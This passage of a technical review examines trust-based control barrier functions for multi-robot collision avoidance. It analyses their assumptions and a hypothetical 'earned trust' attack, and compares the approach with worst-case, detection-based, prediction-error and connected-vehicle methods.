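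In their 2022 preprint, Parwana and colleagues report a threshold of 1.0 and give the margin score as the tanh of the margin, which is always below 1. No trust score could be positive with these settings, yet their plots show positive trust and rising values of α. The threshold also contradicts their definition, which requires a value below 1. The simulation must have used a different threshold or a different function.

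Parwana and Panagou ran a similar scenario in 2023, again with three unicycles, a chaser and uncooperative robots. This time the filter with every α fixed at 0.8 became infeasible partway through. They then gave the fixed-rate controller an advantage by assuming it could identify fellow ego agents, and set α to 2.0 for those and 0.8 for the rest. This filter steered the robots so far from the others that they failed to reach their goals. The trust-based robots came closer to the edge of the safe set and stayed inside it.

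In their account of the run, the chased robot veered right for the first 1.5 seconds, and its trust in the other two ego agents rose because they did not seem to be chasing it. Its trust in the chaser was zero or slightly negative, which hardly affected α. When the chased robot turned back to the left, its trust in the other two ego agents became negative because they now seemed to be moving towards it. Later the chaser slowed as it came near, and the chased robot's trust in it became positive, so α for the chaser rose for a while.

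The chaser slowed as it got close because Parwana and Panagou gave it a type of controller, also used in 2022, that makes the distance to a target decay exponentially. A chaser that kept its speed to the end would have been a harder test.

The robots also had more information than the description of the scenario suggests. Parwana and Panagou say that no ego agent knew the identity of any other, but for the direction score, each one expected its fellow ego agents to move parallel to one axis and the remaining robots to move parallel to the other. These expectations separated the two groups in advance, and they were accurate for the robots that crossed at constant speed.

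A second scenario mixed robots with different dynamics. Two ego agents were unicycles. The other two controlled their acceleration and so needed two rate parameters for each neighbour, which started at 0.4 and 0.8. A chaser pursued one of the unicycles, while an uncooperative robot crossed at constant velocity and the ego agents had to stay out of its cone of vision. Parwana and Panagou report that the fixed-rate controller was again very conservative by comparison. This supports their claim that the method works for groups of different kinds of robot, though they give no arrival times or distances for the comparison.

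All these results come from individual simulated runs. Neither paper repeats a multi-robot scenario from varied starting positions or reports how often the robots collide or arrive. For the scenarios with three unicycles, the two papers and the code notes describe only three fixed settings: 0.8 for every neighbour, about 2.4 for every neighbour, and the split between 2.0 and 0.8. A better-tuned constant might have done well in the same scenarios. The trust rule also has settings, including the scaling factor, the threshold, the expected directions and the function f_α. In 2022, Parwana and colleagues left the effect of such choices to future work, and the 2023 scenarios do not vary them.

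## What is guaranteed when intent is unknown or hostile

In 2022, Parwana and colleagues designed their controller to keep every barrier function at or above zero, for safety, and to keep the robot as close as possible to the path it would take if it were alone, to limit conservatism. Different parts of the design serve these two objectives.

The safety filter requires the barrier condition to hold for the most harmful velocity each neighbour might have. The trust score affects this constraint only through α. If the score is too high, an attacker can come closer before the ego agent has to react, but at h = 0 the constraint still does not allow h to decrease further. If the score is too low, the ego agent takes an unnecessary detour. A wrong score therefore changes how much room the ego agent gives its neighbours, but safety depends on whether the filter's premises are true.

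### What the safety claim assumes

The ego agent must observe its neighbours perfectly. The 2022 paper assumes exact measurements of every agent's state, and in 2023 Parwana and Panagou added exact velocities. If the ego agent overestimates a gap by 10 cm, the filter lets the true gap shrink to 10 cm less than the minimum clearance. The effect of a velocity error depends on α. If a neighbour approaches 0.2 m/s faster than the ego agent estimates, h can fall towards −0.2/α, which is 25 cm too close with α = 0.8 but only 5 cm with α = 4. A larger α helps because the filter reacts more strongly to each centimetre lost. If the designer knows how large the errors can be, extra clearance covers them.

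The ego agent must also know how much a neighbour's velocity can change between two observations. Parwana and colleagues checked their bound of 10 per cent per 0.05-second step against their simulated robots, which all had smooth controllers. If a neighbour passing sideways at 2 m/s turns straight towards the ego agent within one step, the gap shrinks by 9 cm more than planned, because the filter allowed for an approach of at most 0.2 m/s. The ego agent observes the new velocity at the next step, but by then the constraint may require a control input that the agent cannot produce.

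Parwana and colleagues suggest learning the bound on a neighbour's motion from past observations, for instance with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each estimate an uncertainty range. An adversary has no reason to stay within a bound learned this way, and if it moved gently during the learning period, the bound would be too tight. A bound based on what the neighbour's motors can do would avoid this but make the ego agent more cautious.

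Finally, the ego agent needs enough control authority to escape. The 2022 safety proof assumes unlimited control and covers a single constraint. For several neighbours, Parwana and colleagues assume that every h stays positive as long as some positive α keeps the filter feasible. The 2023 theorem allows for limited control, but it applies only if a permitted control exists at all times, and one may not exist when a robot faces a pursuer it cannot outrun.

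### An attacker that first earns trust

A patient attacker could try to exploit the trust score. The example below is hypothetical, and neither trust paper reports testing such an attack.

Suppose a neighbour behaves harmlessly for a while, and its trust score stays at 0.4. If α rises at a rate equal to the score, it goes from 0.8 to 4 in eight seconds. The neighbour then charges at 2 m/s at the ego agent, which is standing still. If h is the gap between them in metres, the barrier condition lets the ego agent stand still as long as αh is at least 2. The ego agent therefore starts to retreat at 2.5 m if α is still 0.8, and at 0.5 m if α has risen to 4. Either distance is enough for a robot that can change its speed instantly.

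If the ego agent can accelerate at only 2 m/s², however, it needs one second to match the attacker's speed. The attacker covers 2 m in that time and the ego agent 1 m, so the gap must be at least 1 m when the ego agent starts to accelerate. With α = 0.8 the gap is 2.5 m, and the filter never requires more than 1.6 m/s². The relaxation to α = 4 that the attacker earned causes a collision, because the gap is then only 0.5 m and the filter requires 8 m/s². The attacker hits the ego agent about 0.3 seconds later, when the ego agent has reached only 0.6 m/s.

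The trust score reacts too late to prevent this. With a scaling factor and threshold of 0.5, and a top speed of 2 m/s for the ego agent, the score stays positive until the gap is down to 27 cm, so α keeps rising for most of the charge. An attacker might also gain trust during a chase. In the 2023 simulation, trust in the chaser became positive because it slowed down and the uncooperative robots steered far away. A hostile robot could slow down on purpose at such a moment and then speed up.

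This example violates the premise about control, because the filter assumes the ego agent can change its speed instantly. A barrier function that models the acceleration limit would restore the margin. For example, h could be the gap minus the distance needed to match the neighbour's speed, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the maximum acceleration. Against a neighbour charging at a steady 2 m/s, this h reaches zero at a gap of 1 m. Even with α = 4, the ego agent then starts to retreat at 1.5 m, where full acceleration is enough.

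A cap on α would also work. The acceleration the filter first requires is α times the attacker's speed, so capping α at 1 keeps that acceleration within 2 m/s² and starts the retreat at 2 m. Parwana and Panagou's definition already confines the rates to a bounded set, but the designer has to choose that set to suit the robot's acceleration and the fastest neighbour it may meet. Both remedies lose some of the benefit of trust, because the ego agent would back away from a harmless robot that approaches at 2 m/s and intends to stop a metre away.

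### Other ways to handle doubtful neighbours

Several other methods handle the same problem without scoring how a neighbour moves. Usevitch and Panagou plan for the most harmful control an adversary could apply (*Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, 2021). Mustafa and Panagou identify adversaries first and plan for the worst only from those (*Adversary Detection and Resilient Control for Multi-Agent Systems*). Huriot and Sibai tighten or loosen the constraint according to how wrong earlier predictions were (*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, 2024). Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues do use trust, but base it on whether a car's reported behaviour is plausible (*Safe and Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, 2025).

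| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-based rates (Parwana and Panagou) | Perfect observation, known bound on velocity change, an escape at all times | No collision while the assumptions hold | Needs a cap or a better barrier against earned trust |
| Worst-case design (Usevitch and Panagou) | Known dynamics and control limits, enough control to offset the adversaries | No collision, even between samples | Distance from neighbours that never attack |
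| Detection (Mustafa and Panagou) | Known goals, same control limits for adversaries | Detection before a collision | Time to observe, possible false alarms |
| Prediction errors (Huriot and Sibai) | Bounded errors, a feasible filter | A limit on the average error of the constraint | Slower travel, single collisions still possible |
| Connected cars (Ahmad and colleagues) | Honest coordinator, bounded noise, attackers that avoid crashes | Safe gaps between real cars | Roadside equipment, caution towards new arrivals |

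### Worst cases and detection

In worst-case design, the non-adversarial agents choose controls that offset the greatest harm the adversaries could do at that moment. Usevitch and Panagou cover limited controls, unsynchronized clocks and barrier functions of high relative degree. Garg and colleagues describe an application to robots that chase others.

Under this design, an attacker gains nothing by behaving well. With α = 0.8, the stationary ego agent of the example would back away from any robot within 2.5 m that can move at 2 m/s, whether or not it is moving, so the agent could not work 1 m from a parked one. Parwana and Panagou want to avoid this conservatism, and their bound on velocity change does so by letting the filter treat a parked robot as parked.

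Worst-case design also covers the time between commands. The proofs for rate-tunable CBFs treat the control as continuous, but a computer holds each command until it calculates the next. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) adds a margin to the barrier condition proportional to the sampling interval. For two robots on a line that can each move at 2 m/s, this adds 20 cm of distance at an interval of 0.05 seconds and 40 cm at 0.1 seconds.

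Usevitch's main contribution is to extend the worst-case approach to matrix CBFs, which replace the number h with a symmetric matrix. A state is safe if none of the matrix's eigenvalues is negative. One matrix can express a combination of requirements, such as meeting at least two out of three conditions. Usevitch defines an adversary's control as the one that minimises its contribution to the matrix's rate of change. This definition works for a single number, but two matrices do not always have an order. Suppose an adversary stands between two robots and the matrix contains its distance to each. Driving towards one robot takes it away from the other, so no control is the worst for both, and the definition does not identify a worst case. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves tests on groups of robots to future work.

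Detecting adversarial neighbours could limit caution to those that warrant it. In Mustafa and Panagou's method, each robot calculates how soon it could reach the boundary of the safe set if it evades as well as it can and its neighbour acts as harmfully as possible. It then calculates a critical zone, which is the distance the two could close in a period somewhat longer than that. It classes a neighbour as adversarial if it stays within this zone for a set time and makes no progress towards its own goal. The filter then assumes that this neighbour will apply the most harmful control.

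In a simulation of three robots, one gave up its goal after 800 seconds and began to chase another. The method detected the chase at 907 seconds. Without a response, the chaser would have hit its target at 1,116 seconds, 209 seconds after detection. With the response, the chased robot escaped and still reached its goal. This attack was slow, however. The charge in the earlier example covers 2.5 m in little more than a second, which leaves far less time to observe the attacker.

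The test for progress also has gaps. A neighbour whose goal lies behind the ego agent makes progress while it charges, so it never meets the second condition. A robot that turns away from its goal to escape a chaser can meet both conditions and look adversarial itself. The safety proof for the response is also weak, because it shows that the filter is feasible by letting a rate multiplier take whatever value is needed, and a filter can stay feasible this way right up to a collision. Mustafa and Panagou assume that adversaries have the same control limits as other agents, which helps against one chaser in open space but not against several that surround their target.

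### Learning from errors and evidence

In Huriot and Sibai's method, the ego agent predicts its neighbours' paths with any kind of predictor, without judging their intentions, and adds an adjustable term to the barrier condition. At regular intervals it compares the predicted paths with the real ones and calculates a loss, which is positive if the constraint was looser than the true one and negative if it was stricter. The agent tightens the constraint when the loss is above the designer's target and loosens it when the loss is below. Huriot and Sibai prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, even if the neighbours move to defeat the predictor.

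A limit on the average loss barely constrains the loss during a single attack. The loss always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so one disastrous interval in a hundred raises the average by at most 0.01. The method does limit how far the constraint can relax. With a negative target, the constraint stays stricter than the true one even when the neighbour is perfectly predictable, whereas α in the trust method can keep growing.

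They tested the method by adding a virtual robot to recorded scenes of pedestrians at Stanford University. In one scene, with a target of −0.2, the robot reached its goal in 19.2 seconds without a collision. Without adaptation it took 13.9 seconds but was in collision for 14 video frames. The choice of target matters, since a target of 0.4 led to 18 collision frames, more than with no adaptation. The pedestrians could not react to the robot, and none of them was trying to hit it, so the test does not show how the method performs against an attacker.

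In the same scene, a baseline robot with perfect predictions and no adaptation was still in collision for 13 frames. Huriot and Sibai attribute this to tracking errors, because their filter chose a velocity and the robot had to accelerate to reach it. The ego agent in the earned-trust example fails for the same reason.

*Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 paper by Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, says that the trust-based CBF method for groups of robots in Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou's 2022 paper cannot be applied directly to traffic because its "specific characterization of agents" does not fit a road network. The 2024 paper does not elaborate, but its threat model suggests a reason. Its attackers falsify messages or invent cars that do not exist, in order to block traffic or make other cars collide, while avoiding crashes themselves. A trust score based on how hard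 a neighbour makes it to avoid a collision would miss much of this.

In their system, a roadside unit coordinates the cars at a junction without traffic lights and checks whether each car's data are consistent with physics and the rules of the road. Passing a check adds 0.6 to the evidence in a car's favour, while failing one adds between 1 and 1,000 to the evidence against it. One failure of the most heavily weighted check therefore outweighs 1,600 passes. The resulting trust score, between 0 and 1, multiplies a fixed rate, which is the maximum rate allowed. A newly arrived car has a score of 0, so the car behind it may not use up any of its safety margin.

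Ahmad and colleagues also allow for errors in observation. If positions may be wrong by up to 10 cm and speeds by up to 0.1 m/s, their formula adds 38 cm to the following distance. In a simulation with 30 cars, trust-based rates cut the average travel time from 30.1 to 25.0 and fuel use by about 4 per cent compared with a fixed rate of 0.1. Ahmad and colleagues do not report whether a higher fixed rate would have done as well.

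They claim provable safety even when the coordinator mistakes a real car for a fake one, because other cars ignore the suspected fake only if their own cameras do not see it. This protection depends on the cameras' accuracy. In simulations where the vision system was 85 to 95 per cent accurate, they report that at least 95 per cent of runs had no collisions.
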